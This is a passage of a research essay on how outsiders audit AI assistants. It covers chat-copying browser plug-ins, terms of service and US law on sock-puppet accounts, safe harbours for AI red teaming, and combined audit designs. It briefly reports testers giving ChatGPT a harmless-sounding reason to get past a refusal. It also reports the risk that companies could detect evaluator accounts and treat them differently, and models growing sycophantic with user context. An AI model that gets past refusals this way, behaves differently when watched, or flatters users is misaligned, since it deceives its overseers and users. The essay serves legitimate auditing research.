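The publisher had added the copying in an automatic update in July 2025, so earlier users had agreed to a version without it. New users saw a consent message that mentioned "ChatAI communication" and presented the monitoring as protection. In its privacy policy, the publisher said it disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes" and shared browsing data with an affiliated data broker.

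Koi sells tools for detecting such plug-ins, so it has an interest in alarming people, but it describes the code in enough detail for others to check. The evidence that the chats were sold is less direct because it comes from the privacy policy. The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* therefore describes the plug-ins in its text as "potentially selling" the chats. The eight million figure counts installations, and some of those users may never have opened an assistant.

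A later investigation found chats that were clearly for sale, though not necessarily from these plug-ins. According to SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages*, the AI expert Lee Dryburgh ran 205 searches on a commercial platform and retrieved about 490 prompts from at least 435 users. The database replaced users' identities with codes but kept the full text of their chats, including names, birth dates and immigration status. Dryburgh also found real patient data that healthcare workers had pasted into assistants.

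A spokesperson quoted in Briefly's *Your AI conversations are a new treasure trove for marketers* said that all the data the company used was "100 percent opt-in" and complied with the GDPR. But the patients had not opted in, even if every user had knowingly done so.

Research donation has the same gap, although donors know what they are giving and to whom, an ethics board has reviewed the plan, and the researchers don't sell the text. These differences matter to a donor, but a patient mentioned in the chats depends on safeguards they have never heard of.

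Chats can leak through chatbot websites as well as plug-ins. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 of these websites and found that 21 passed conversation titles to outside tracking companies. Nine passed on users' prompts word for word.

#### What honest tools can do

The Chrome Web Store already forbids developers to sell user data to data brokers, but that rule did little good here. Seven of the eight plug-ins, all but the Edge version of an ad blocker, carried a "Featured" badge, which for Chrome requires a review by Google's staff.

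Potential donors can't rely on a plug-in's promises either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes another case in which plug-ins asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable data" and then sent whole conversations to their operators about every 30 minutes. An honest research tool might use nearly the same words. Cyber Security News (2026) reported in August on two ad blockers that secretly copied AI chats while blocking ads as promised, so a plug-in that works well isn't necessarily safe.

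Nobody seems to have measured whether such cases have made people less willing to donate. If they have, samples will become smaller and less representative, because the most privacy-conscious people will probably stop donating first. If the donation rate fell from 25 to 15 percent, the range of possible rates among everyone invited would widen from 75 to 85 percentage points.

Stores could stop plug-ins from reading assistants' pages, but this would also end most of the research that depends on recording them. It would be better for stores to check what each plug-in actually sends, and to check again after every update, since Urban VPN began copying chats through an update. Without waiting for the stores, researchers can publish their code, limit the plug-in to the sites under study, show donors each file before it leaves the computer, and have the plug-in remove itself when the study ends.

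## What do terms of service and the law allow an outside tester to do?

A plug-in can break the rules of the company under test even when it does only what it promises and the donor has agreed to everything. Donors accept the assistant's terms of service when they open their accounts, and researchers accept them for every sock puppet. In the United States, breaking such terms is now unlikely to be a crime, but the company can still sue for breach of contract or close the account.

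### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit users from "automatically or programmatically" extracting ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit using a bot or script on Claude's website without explicit permission. Those terms are more than a year old, but the tracking service ConductAtlas captured the same version on October 21, 2026. Microsoft (2025) bans bots and scrapers from Copilot and allows only personal use. SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, bans harvesting Grok's answers and using unauthorised bots.

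Google and Meta have general terms that cover many products. Google forbids automated access only where it violates machine-readable instructions on a page, such as a robots.txt file, which lists pages that programs should not visit. Meta forbids all automated collection without its prior permission, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas. Meta last changed these rules on July 29, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta Terms of Service* (2026).

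| Company and date of terms | Automated access | Extracting answers | False accounts | Sharing an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 1, 2026 | No getting around rate limits or safeguards | No automatic extraction | Registration details must be accurate | Forbidden |
| Anthropic, October 8, 2025 | Only with an API key or explicit permission | No scraping or harvesting beyond what the terms permit | Account details must be correct | Forbidden |
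| Google, general terms, changed July 30, 2026 in Europe | Not against machine-readable instructions | No use of answers to develop AI models | No fake accounts | Users must keep their accounts secure |
| Microsoft, Copilot terms, October 24, 2025 | No bots or scrapers | Only with explicit permission | No fake accounts or false sign-up details | Users may not transfer their login details |
| Meta, general terms, July 29, 2026 | Only with prior permission | Only with prior permission | Facebook has long required one account per person | Facebook has long forbidden it |
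| SpaceXSI, August 14 and October 27, 2026 | No unauthorised bots or scripts | No scraping or harvesting | No fake accounts | Forbidden |

Some of these rules come from related documents. Google (2026) announced the July change for users in the European Economic Area, and ConductAtlas quotes Google's ban on fake accounts. Microsoft's general Services Agreement contains its rules on false and transferred accounts and its ban on extracting data from AI services. VentureBeat's *Microsoft changes services agreement to add restrictions for AI offerings* quoted the ban when Microsoft introduced it. In its summary of the revision that took effect on September 30, Microsoft (2026) lists no change to the account rules or the ban.

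#### Which designs the rules affect

A sock puppet run by software breaks several of these rules at once. Typing the messages by hand solves only the automation problem. An adult researcher who registers as a 13-year-old is still giving false registration details.

A researcher could instead register under their own name and adopt the persona only in conversation, for example by telling ChatGPT that they are a retired farmer. OpenAI's accuracy rule covers registration details, and its terms don't limit how many accounts one person may have. This approach would suit an audit of memory or conversation history, but not one of the effects of registered age. It would be less safe with Claude, because Anthropic's terms also forbid using the service "to deceive any person". Although the model itself isn't a person, an employee reviewing the chat could be deceived.

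Crowdsourced audits comply with the terms more easily. The 800 people who copied questions into their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts used no bots, created no fake identities and did not share their passwords. The terms still treat programs and people differently, a distinction Sandvig and colleagues found absurd in 2014. Copilot would be the difficult case because its terms require personal use, and someone paid to ask it a researcher's questions is hardly using it that way.

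OpenAI's terms give users ownership of ChatGPT's answers, yet a donor who lets a plug-in save those answers is extracting them programmatically. If the plug-in also sends the researchers' questions, it is also operating the account automatically. The rules on account sharing bar researchers from logging in to a donor's account themselves, even at the donor's invitation. Anthropic's terms forbid helping another person to break them, so a plug-in's developer who has a Claude account could be in breach without running the plug-in.

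Terms of service restrict donated exports the least, because users download their own data with the company's export function and nobody automates anything. The API also allows automated testing, under separate commercial terms. These two routes carry the least legal risk, but researchers can't ask the assistant their own questions through donated exports, and API testing leaves out the consumer account.

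Some rules also restrict what a tester may ask. SpaceXSI prohibits "adversarial prompting" without defining it. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate gave ChatGPT a harmless-sounding reason for a request it had refused, as a determined teenager might. If a tester sent the same message to Grok, SpaceXSI could call it a violation.

### The companies' reasons

The most serious reason for these rules is to stop competitors from copying models. A strong model's answers are good training material for a weaker one, and a competitor can collect them through fake accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Providers also want to keep out spammers and programs that use up computing capacity. Privacy is another reason, since a ban on automated extraction gives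 providers grounds to act against plug-ins like those that copied users' chats for profit.

Researchers can reply that audits are much smaller. The roughly 51,000 answers that Wang, Baumann and colleagues collected from websites equal about a third of one percent of the number of exchanges in Anthropic's complaint. Sock puppets also don't put anyone's privacy at risk, because the people in their chats are fictional. The privacy argument is stronger against plug-ins and donated histories, because the data collected through them contains other people's private information.

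The bans on extraction are also broader than the companies need to guard against copying. OpenAI and Anthropic separately prohibit using their products to develop competing models, and those prohibitions would still apply if the companies allowed automated testing.

I think the companies have a point about detection. A hundred new accounts that send the same questions at the same second look much the same whether a university or a competitor runs them, and a company can't tell their purpose from the traffic. That is a reason to have some way of identifying researchers, which the terms mostly lack, but it doesn't justify forbidding the research.

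### Is breaking the terms a crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorised access. The important question for an auditor is whether terms of service can determine which access is authorised. If they could, an adult who posed as a child to register on ChatGPT would be committing a federal offence.

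Sandvig, Karahalios and other researchers, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, sued the US government over this in 2016. They argued that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech. By the time of the final ruling, the case concerned a plan by Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, who co-wrote *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test the sites for discrimination.

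In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that the researchers' plan to break websites' terms of service would not be a crime. He reasoned that these terms are long, change often and are read by few people, and that making violations criminal would let every website's operator write criminal law. Because the research was legal under this reading, Bates dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protected the research.

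The Supreme Court read the act similarly a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for police work. The court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because someone who is allowed into a part of a computer doesn't commit this crime by entering it for a forbidden reason.

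The gate is up for nearly anyone who wants to open a ChatGPT account and ask it questions, including a tester. However, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. Bates had already answered that question for consumer websites, but his ruling doesn't bind other courts.

In May 2022, the Department of Justice made prosecution even less likely by adopting a policy that breaking a website's terms is not enough for federal charges. One of the policy's examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, which is close to what a sock-puppet audit involves. This is only a policy, though, and a later administration can withdraw it.

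The legal risk rises once a company has told a tester to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a start-up had collected data from Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. A federal appeals court in California held that breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that the start-up violated the act by continuing after Facebook sent it a formal demand to stop and blocked its network address. An auditor who gets such a letter and then opens new accounts from another network therefore risks violating the act, even with a donor's permission.

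### What remains is contract law

In April 2022 a federal appeals court found that the hiring-data company hiQ probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by copying public LinkedIn profiles. But later that year, a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who used fake accounts. hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

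A company that sues for breach of contract normally has to show that the breach caused it a loss. Answering a few thousand questions costs an assistant's maker very little, so the main loss an audit threatens is from bad publicity. X Corp., which owns the social network X, tried to recover that kind of loss from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that later tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts.

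The Center for Countering Digital Hate had scraped posts from X for reports on hate speech. X sued in 2023, claiming that advertisers had withdrawn and that it had lost tens of millions of dollars. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it was about punishing the defendants for their speech. X had not claimed that the reports were false, and Breyer ruled that it couldn't use a contract claim about scraping to collect damages for how other people responded to them. He also dismissed a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because the losses X described were not damage to computers or data.

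X appealed. Even if Breyer's reasoning is right, it protects publication better than it protects data collection, and a company could still ask for a court order to stop the scraping. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with US users to private arbitration but exempt requests for court orders against "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services.

Companies can also write terms that make a claim easier to win. When Meta sued the data company Bright Data, a federal judge found in January 2024 that Meta's terms did not cover scraping by someone who wasn't logged in. The clause ConductAtlas quotes now applies whether or not the collector is logged in to Facebook. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages in advance, at $15,000 for every million posts someone accesses beyond its daily limit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech in court, objected that X's terms "will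 stifle independent research", according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. X's terms also govern Grok when people use it within X, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026).

A tester who breaks the terms could owe more than damages, because Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceXSI all require users to cover certain losses and legal costs that result. Under OpenAI's US terms, this applies only to businesses and organisations, which might include a university whose staff open accounts on its behalf. Disputes between SpaceXSI and American users go to courts in two Texas counties. European users generally have a stronger position. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the law of the user's own country governs private use, and either side can go to the user's local courts.

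### Losing the account

The most immediate risk is losing an account, which a company can close without going to court. SpaceXSI can do so at its sole discretion and without notice. Microsoft can do the same with access to Copilot, "and potentially all other Services", so someone who takes part in an audit might also lose their email and stored files. In its European terms, OpenAI promises to act "reasonably and objectively" and to try to warn users so they can export their data first. All three companies let users appeal.

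In a crowdsourced audit or a plug-in study, participants bear this risk. They may lose years of conversations, whereas a sock puppet's owner loses some weeks of work. Researchers should explain this on the consent form and could ask participants to download a copy of their conversations before the study begins.

Account closures can also bias a result. Suppose an auditor starts with 164 accounts per group, and the company closes 20 in the group whose histories mention drugs but only two in the control group. The surviving accounts are no longer a random sample, because the company has removed the ones its software flagged as most suspicious. The auditor should report closures by group and treat them as a finding, since a higher closure rate in one group is itself a difference in treatment.

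#### Two disputes with Facebook

A platform can disrupt outside research by disabling the researchers' accounts, as Facebook did to Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University. They ran the Ad Observatory, for which thousands of volunteers installed a plug-in that copied the political ads they saw on Facebook and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. In October 2020 Facebook sent a letter demanding that the project stop. The researchers continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. They also lost access to Facebook's official tools for studying ads and posts, which they needed for other research.

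Facebook argued that the plug-in collected information about people who hadn't agreed to it. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose ads were public. Mozilla had reviewed the plug-in's code and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Facebook also cited a privacy order that the US Federal Trade Commission had imposed on it in 2019. Two days after the closures, an official at the commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent good-faith research.

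AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, used a plug-in to record the Instagram feeds of about 1,500 volunteers and learn which kinds of pictures Instagram favoured. In May 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and EU data protection law. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if they couldn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and ended the project in July. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

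No court ruled on either project, so the case law alone gives too favourable a picture of what researchers can do. Both projects involved real users who had agreed to take part, the kind of study that Sandvig and colleagues had thought safer than sock puppets.

#### How the forecast about sock puppets has fared

The 2014 forecast that the law would keep sock puppets rare was wrong for social networks and search engines. It was too pessimistic about criminal law, as two of its authors helped to prove by going to court.

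Assistant audits such as Jarin and colleagues' have used only two or three personas each. Terms of service may deter some researchers, but they can't be the main cause of the small numbers, because X's terms are just as strict and Morosini and colleagues still ran a far larger audit there. Bot detection and the work of writing a history for each persona probably matter more.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Software companies have long made such promises to security researchers who report flaws privately. In 2018, the Knight Institute asked Facebook to make a similar promise to journalists and researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies offer both legal and technical protection. The legal part is a commitment not to sue over good-faith research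 that follows rules on disclosing findings. The technical part protects researchers' accounts from suspension.

The technical part is harder to design. To avoid suspending researchers' accounts, a company has to know which ones they are, but then it could also give those accounts better answers. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could decide who qualifies, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. For an audit of personalisation, I would combine the two. A university could keep a sealed list of the researchers' accounts and confirm to the company that an account was on it only after the company had suspended that account, so the other accounts would remain secret.

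Companies have adopted only small parts of this. In a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, Google allows adversarial prompting within its own safety and bug testing programmes. SpaceXSI lets people bypass safeguards if they belong to its official testing team or have its written consent. OpenAI's consumer terms and Microsoft's Copilot terms contain no exception for research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, published a standard promise for AI testing that companies can adopt.

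Most of these exceptions are for people who try to break a safeguard. A researcher who wants to know whether women get worse medical advice than men isn't trying to break one, and may have no single flaw to report. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt AI research from the law against circumventing technical locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

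### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU has gone further and made access a legal duty for some companies. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has formally designated them. It gives researchers two routes:

- They can ask for data that isn't public. A national authority first checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. The data must serve research on systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health or elections. This route opened in October 2025.
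- They can collect data that is already public on the platform, and the company must allow this without undue delay. Researchers at nonprofits qualify too.

The second route can override terms of service. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms stopped eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. But an assistant's answer to a logged-in user isn't public, so this part of the law is of little use for the audits described here.

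Researchers could learn more through the first route because they could ask for data that exports leave out, such as the filters' decisions. They could also ask how often the assistant refuses requests from accounts that the company's software has classified as underage, which no outside test can measure.

All this depends on designation, and a standalone assistant fits the law's categories poorly. A private chat doesn't spread information to the public as a platform does. ChatGPT's web search is more like a search engine, and OpenAI reported that about 120 million people in the EU used it each month in the six months to September 2025. That is well above the threshold, but the Commission must still designate it before Article 40 applies. At the start of 2026, the Commission had designated Google Search, Bing and X but no standalone assistant. That January, it opened an investigation into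 Grok's use on X. Researchers may therefore get data on an assistant's use inside a designated service sooner than data on its use through its own website.

Official data can be wrong. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had prepared for researchers left out about half of its American users, whose political leanings it couldn't estimate. A researcher in Italy had noticed that the data didn't match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. Data can also be accurate but come from an unusual period. Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook around the 2020 US election, and Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its news feed during that time, which reduced how much untrustworthy news people saw.

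Data from sock puppets and donors can reveal errors like these because the company doesn't prepare it. If a company's data showed that its assistant refuses 2 percent of medical questions and donors' exports showed 10 percent, the difference would need an explanation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two companies gave outsiders internal access. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

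OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Access of this kind could help explain why an answer changed, which is the question outside tests handle worst. Someone inside the company may be able to find out which part of the product it changed. These details are also the most likely to count as confidential, so readers may learn that there is a cause but not what it is. A delay matters less when a problem is lasting than when the product changes every few weeks, because by then a report could describe a version nobody uses any more.

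Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But those examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, which takes different skills from checking whether two users get equal treatment.

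Still, the new agreements show that companies will accept some outside scrutiny. A company that already gives six outsiders access similar to an employee's could also let a university run a few hundred labelled test accounts, with far less risk to its secrets.

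## Can the designs be combined to cover each other's gaps?

Researchers who test real people's accounts can't choose what those accounts contain, so those who want to control the contents usually have to invent them. The table compares the main outside designs on this and other points, and its last row is a test run by the company itself.

| Design | Whose account? | Is the personalisation real? | Can it show cause? | Scale so far | Whose consent? | Exposure to contract bans |
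|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API test | None | No, the model reacts only to what researchers paste in | Yes, for the pasted text | Tens of thousands of answers | Nobody's, if the prompts are invented | Low |
| Sock puppets | The researchers' | Yes, but in response to an invented history | Yes, for traits assigned at random | Two or three personas on assistants, 1,120 accounts on X | Nobody's | High |
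| Crowdsourced audit | The participants' | Yes | For the question, but not for participants' traits | 800 users for Wang, Ho and Koyejo | The participants' | Low for most products |
| Donated exports | The donors' | Yes | No | 300 donors for Karnam and colleagues, 1,252 for Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | The donors', though their chats also describe other people | Very low |
| Plug-in that sends questions | The donors' | Yes | Yes, for memory on or off | Apparently untried | The donors' | High |
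| Company's own test | None needed | Yes, if the test uses the product's own software | Yes, for anything the company can change | 1.1 million prompts at OpenAI | Whatever the company's terms require | None |

A combined audit can draw on the strengths of several designs, but it is as legally risky as its riskiest part, which is usually the sock puppets. Researchers often hide that these accounts are fake so that the platform treats them normally, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025).

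### Real histories in invented accounts

The best example of a combined design comes from research on whether YouTube's recommendations push people towards extreme videos. Viewing records show what people watched, but not what they would have watched if they had simply followed the recommendations. Most sock-puppet audits use bots that follow rules written by researchers, as in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), where bots looked for abortion videos. Such bots show what YouTube offers, but not whether a real person with the same history would have chosen something more extreme anyway.

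In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues gave invented accounts the histories of real people. They started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and selected 125 histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 came from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right news. Far-right histories made up about 1 percent of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two.

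For each history, the experiment had three steps:

1. Four logged-in accounts watched the person's first 60 videos at the same time, which gave YouTube the same information about each account.
2. One account went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.
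3. The researchers compared how partisan the last 60 videos were in each account.

They ran this up to three times per history, producing 1,304 sequences of videos. Because the four accounts started out alike, comparing the real person's choices with what the rule-following accounts watched separates what the person chose from what YouTube would have served.

The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the accounts that kept copying the person. The gap was largest for people who had watched the most far-right content. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points, so 20 more widened it by half to three quarters of a standard deviation (0.08 points).

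In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right viewing history started watching videos from a centrist viewer's history. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after the accounts had watched 30 to 40 centrist ones, but the homepage still showed a few after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences. The experiment supports this for YouTube in early 2023, but people's real viewing histories don't reflect preference alone. If YouTube had introduced someone to a far-right channel in 2021, the method would count their later visits to it as their own choice. The bots also squeezed several months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected the recommendations.

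### Replaying a donated history to an assistant

The same approach could show how a real user's history affects an assistant's answers. For each donor, an auditor would open four new accounts, send the donor's past messages from two of them and leave the other two empty. The auditor would then send the same question from all four at the same moment. If answers differ more between the pairs than within them, the history has an effect.

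No published study seems to have done this with a consumer assistant. The nearest precedent is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025). Jain and Park gave language models two weeks of conversation context from 38 real users and measured how readily the models agreed with them. Profiles like those a memory feature stores had the largest effect, increasing agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example. Some models also became more agreeable when the context was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user. An auditor therefore needs control accounts that contain somebody else's history as well as empty ones.

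Replaying a whole history is slow. The donors in Karnam and colleagues' study had sent an average of about 2,750 messages each, which would take 55 hours per account to replay at 150 messages every three hours, the limit used in the comparison of APIs and websites. The accounts also have to stay unbanned until the replay ends. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), TikTok banned five of the researchers' bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned bots so quickly that the audit could not run there.

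#### The conversation stops making sense

A video is the same whichever account watches it, but an assistant writes a new answer every time. Suppose a donor asked for three cheap dinners and then wrote "the second one, but without nuts". When a new account replays those messages, the second dinner is a different dish that may never have contained nuts. The donor never had this conversation, and the mismatch grows with every turn.

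This is why the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) replayed only the first message of each chat. An auditor could cut the 55 hours to about nine by doing the same. But Karnam and colleagues' donors sent six messages per conversation on average, so the auditor would lose five sixths of their messages, including many of the details that people add only when the assistant asks.

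The auditor could instead paste each old conversation into the new account as a block of text. This preserves both the user's and the assistant's messages, but Jarin and colleagues' results with pasted documents suggest that the assistant may treat a pasted transcript differently from a live conversation.

#### The assistant has changed since

Some donated histories go back to December 2022, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. Replaying them in a new account would use the current model and memory software instead. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT makes nearly all its memory entries without being asked, so the same messages could easily leave different entries in the new account. Replaying the same history twice would show how much the entries vary by chance. Comparing them with the donor's memory page would show how far the replay has drifted from the original.

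A replay therefore estimates what the assistant would tell someone who sent all these messages this week. It can help show whether real histories affect its answers, but it doesn't measure what the donor's own assistant says.

#### The donor's secrets are in another account

Each replay copies the donor's messages into an account that the researchers control, where the donor can't delete them. Consent to having one's chats read doesn't cover this, so researchers should ask for separate consent to the replay.

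Hosseinmardi and colleagues used more than 150 Google accounts, clearing the watch history after each experiment before reusing the account. This would be a mistake with an assistant, because details can survive deletion. Jarin and colleagues warn that people who share an account could retrieve each other's information for this reason. Similarly, one donor's illness could affect the answers in the next donor's replay. Every replay therefore needs a new account, which makes the method expensive. Replacing the donor's details with invented ones would protect privacy better, but it would also change the history under test.

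### Letting an AI agent play the user

A language model that plays the donor could respond to whatever the assistant says, which would keep the conversation coherent. Morosini and colleagues used this approach for their accounts on X. They took the personas' demographics from US census data and their politics from a Pew Research Center typology, then used GPT-4o to choose how each persona reacted to every post.

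Each persona had 80 accounts, split at random into four groups of 20. One group kept the persona's own profile, and each of the others showed X a different age, gender or location.

GPT-4o may be poor at imitating, say, an older conservative in Texas. Morosini and colleagues write that its "potential biases cancel out under within-persona differencing", because the same bias is present in every group. Later in the paper they add an important limitation, which is that this applies only to additive biases.

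Let $s$ be the signal that the platform sees and $b$ the agent's bias, meaning the difference between its behaviour and a real person's. Any average outcome can be written as

$$m(s,b)=f(s)+g(b)+h(s,b),$$

where $h$ is the part that depends on the signal and the bias in combination. Subtracting one group from another gives

$$m(s_1,b)-m(s_0,b)=f(s_1)-f(s_0)+h(s_1,b)-h(s_0,b).$$

The term $g(b)$ disappears, but the terms with $h$ remain unless the bias has the same effect under both signals.

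Suppose every feed starts with 20 percent political posts. For each 1 percent of political posts that a user likes, the platform raises that share by 0.2 percentage points for a young account and 0.5 points for an old one. A real person who likes 10 percent of political posts would see 22 percent political content with a young account and 25 percent with an old one, a gap of 3 points. An agent that likes 30 percent would see 26 and 35 percent, a gap of 9 points. The agent's excess liking is the same for both accounts, but it triples the measured gap between them.

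In Morosini and colleagues' results, the effect of a signal varied between personas, which suggests that X may respond to signals and behaviour together. However, the personas started from different ages and places, and the size of the change varied with these starting points, which could explain some of the difference. The instructions to GPT-4o added a bias by encouraging it to react to at least one post in every five, so none of the accounts represents a person who scrolls without clicking.

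The comparison is still valid evidence of how X treated these accounts, but X may treat people differently. An auditor could partly test this by running the same persona with a second language model. If the gap between the groups changes, the agent's behaviour is affecting the result.

With an assistant, the agent writes the messages, so its bias enters the account as text. Researchers have already run automated personas on AI companion apps. These apps often behave differently on a new account, so in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), each persona talked about its childhood, work, friends and current troubles before beginning the test scenarios. To compare groups, an auditor can have the agent write the opening message of every conversation once, then send the same text from all the accounts. The agent then has to improvise only after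 the assistant's replies diverge.

### What a company can change

OpenAI can avoid most of these problems because it doesn't need an account to test its own product. Eloundou and colleagues took the first messages of real chats and generated new answers with only the user's name changed. This is the design of the résumé experiment, applied to messages from the assistant's own users. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats, usually because its memory had saved it or the user had entered it in the settings.

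The study used 1.1 million English prompts that subscribers had sent between late 2023 and January 9, 2024. The prompts covered 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or a cover letter. The study tested six models using names typical of women or men and of four racial groups.

The researchers used GPT-4o to grade the answers. For each prompt, they gave it one answer written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without labeling which was which. GPT-4o then judged whether giving one to women and the other to men would be a harmful stereotype. In an earlier version, the researchers had labeled the answers by gender, and GPT-4o rated almost any difference as harmful.

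Chance can also produce pairs that look like stereotypes. One user asked for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks either meaning half the time for everybody, then in a quarter of pairs the woman gets education and the man gets engineering. In another quarter it is the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted the second kind of pair from the first:

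$$H=\Pr(\text{stereotype})-\Pr(\text{reversed stereotype}).$$

If the name has no effect, $H$ is zero however much the answers vary.

For random prompts, the stereotype rate $H$ was below 0.1 percent. Story writing produced the most stereotypes, with a rate above 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five models stayed below 1 percent on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o about gender stereotypes (correlation of 0.86) but much less about stereotypes of Hispanic users (0.34), so the results on race are less certain.

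The study also tested earlier versions of four models, saved before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. Stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in those versions as in the final models. An outsider couldn't have run this comparison, because OpenAI doesn't release the earlier versions.

All six models are now old, so the numbers don't describe today's ChatGPT. The test also changes only the name, so it misses any effect of what people write about and how they write. For example, it can't detect whether ChatGPT gives worse answers to people who make spelling mistakes.

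#### What an outsider could check

OpenAI published the text with which ChatGPT passed a user's custom instructions to the model. An outsider can use it to repeat the test through the API with a newer model, replacing the private prompts, which are not available, with prompts from public collections such as WildChat. The API can't fully imitate ChatGPT's memory, however. This is a serious gap because, for GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were about twice as common when the user's name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. An outsider who used only the API would probably have measured about half the rate found with memory.

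An auditor can fill this gap with sock puppets on the website by telling each one's assistant a name and checking that the assistant saved it. In the OpenAI study, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as ordinary ones. At that ratio, an auditor needs about 950 independent pairs of answers to detect an $H$ of 1 percent with 80 percent power, and about 9,500 pairs to detect 0.1 percent. A small team could therefore realistically test story-writing, but checking the rate for all chats would take 19,000 answers. Evaluators embedded at OpenAI could rerun the original test on current models, if their agreements cover it.

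### A worked example: education and medical advice

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether ChatGPT gives less detailed medical advice to people it takes to be less educated. Two studies give reason to suspect that it does. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, in which GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as less educated or less fluent in English. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite Omar, Soffer and colleagues, who analysed 1.7 million model outputs and found that changing only the patient's identity altered recommendations on tests and referrals. But the researchers in both studies put the description into the prompt, so their results don't show what a consumer product does with years of stored conversations.

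#### Donated histories supply the questions

An auditor can take questions from donated chats so that the audit uses ones people really ask. In the health conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, general questions, such as how doctors treat high blood pressure, were the most common type, at 28 to 49 percent depending on the country. Using the study's rubric, raters put 33 to 48 percent of conversations about a person's own condition or symptoms in the high-risk group, compared with 8 to 12 percent of the general ones. The audit should include both types.

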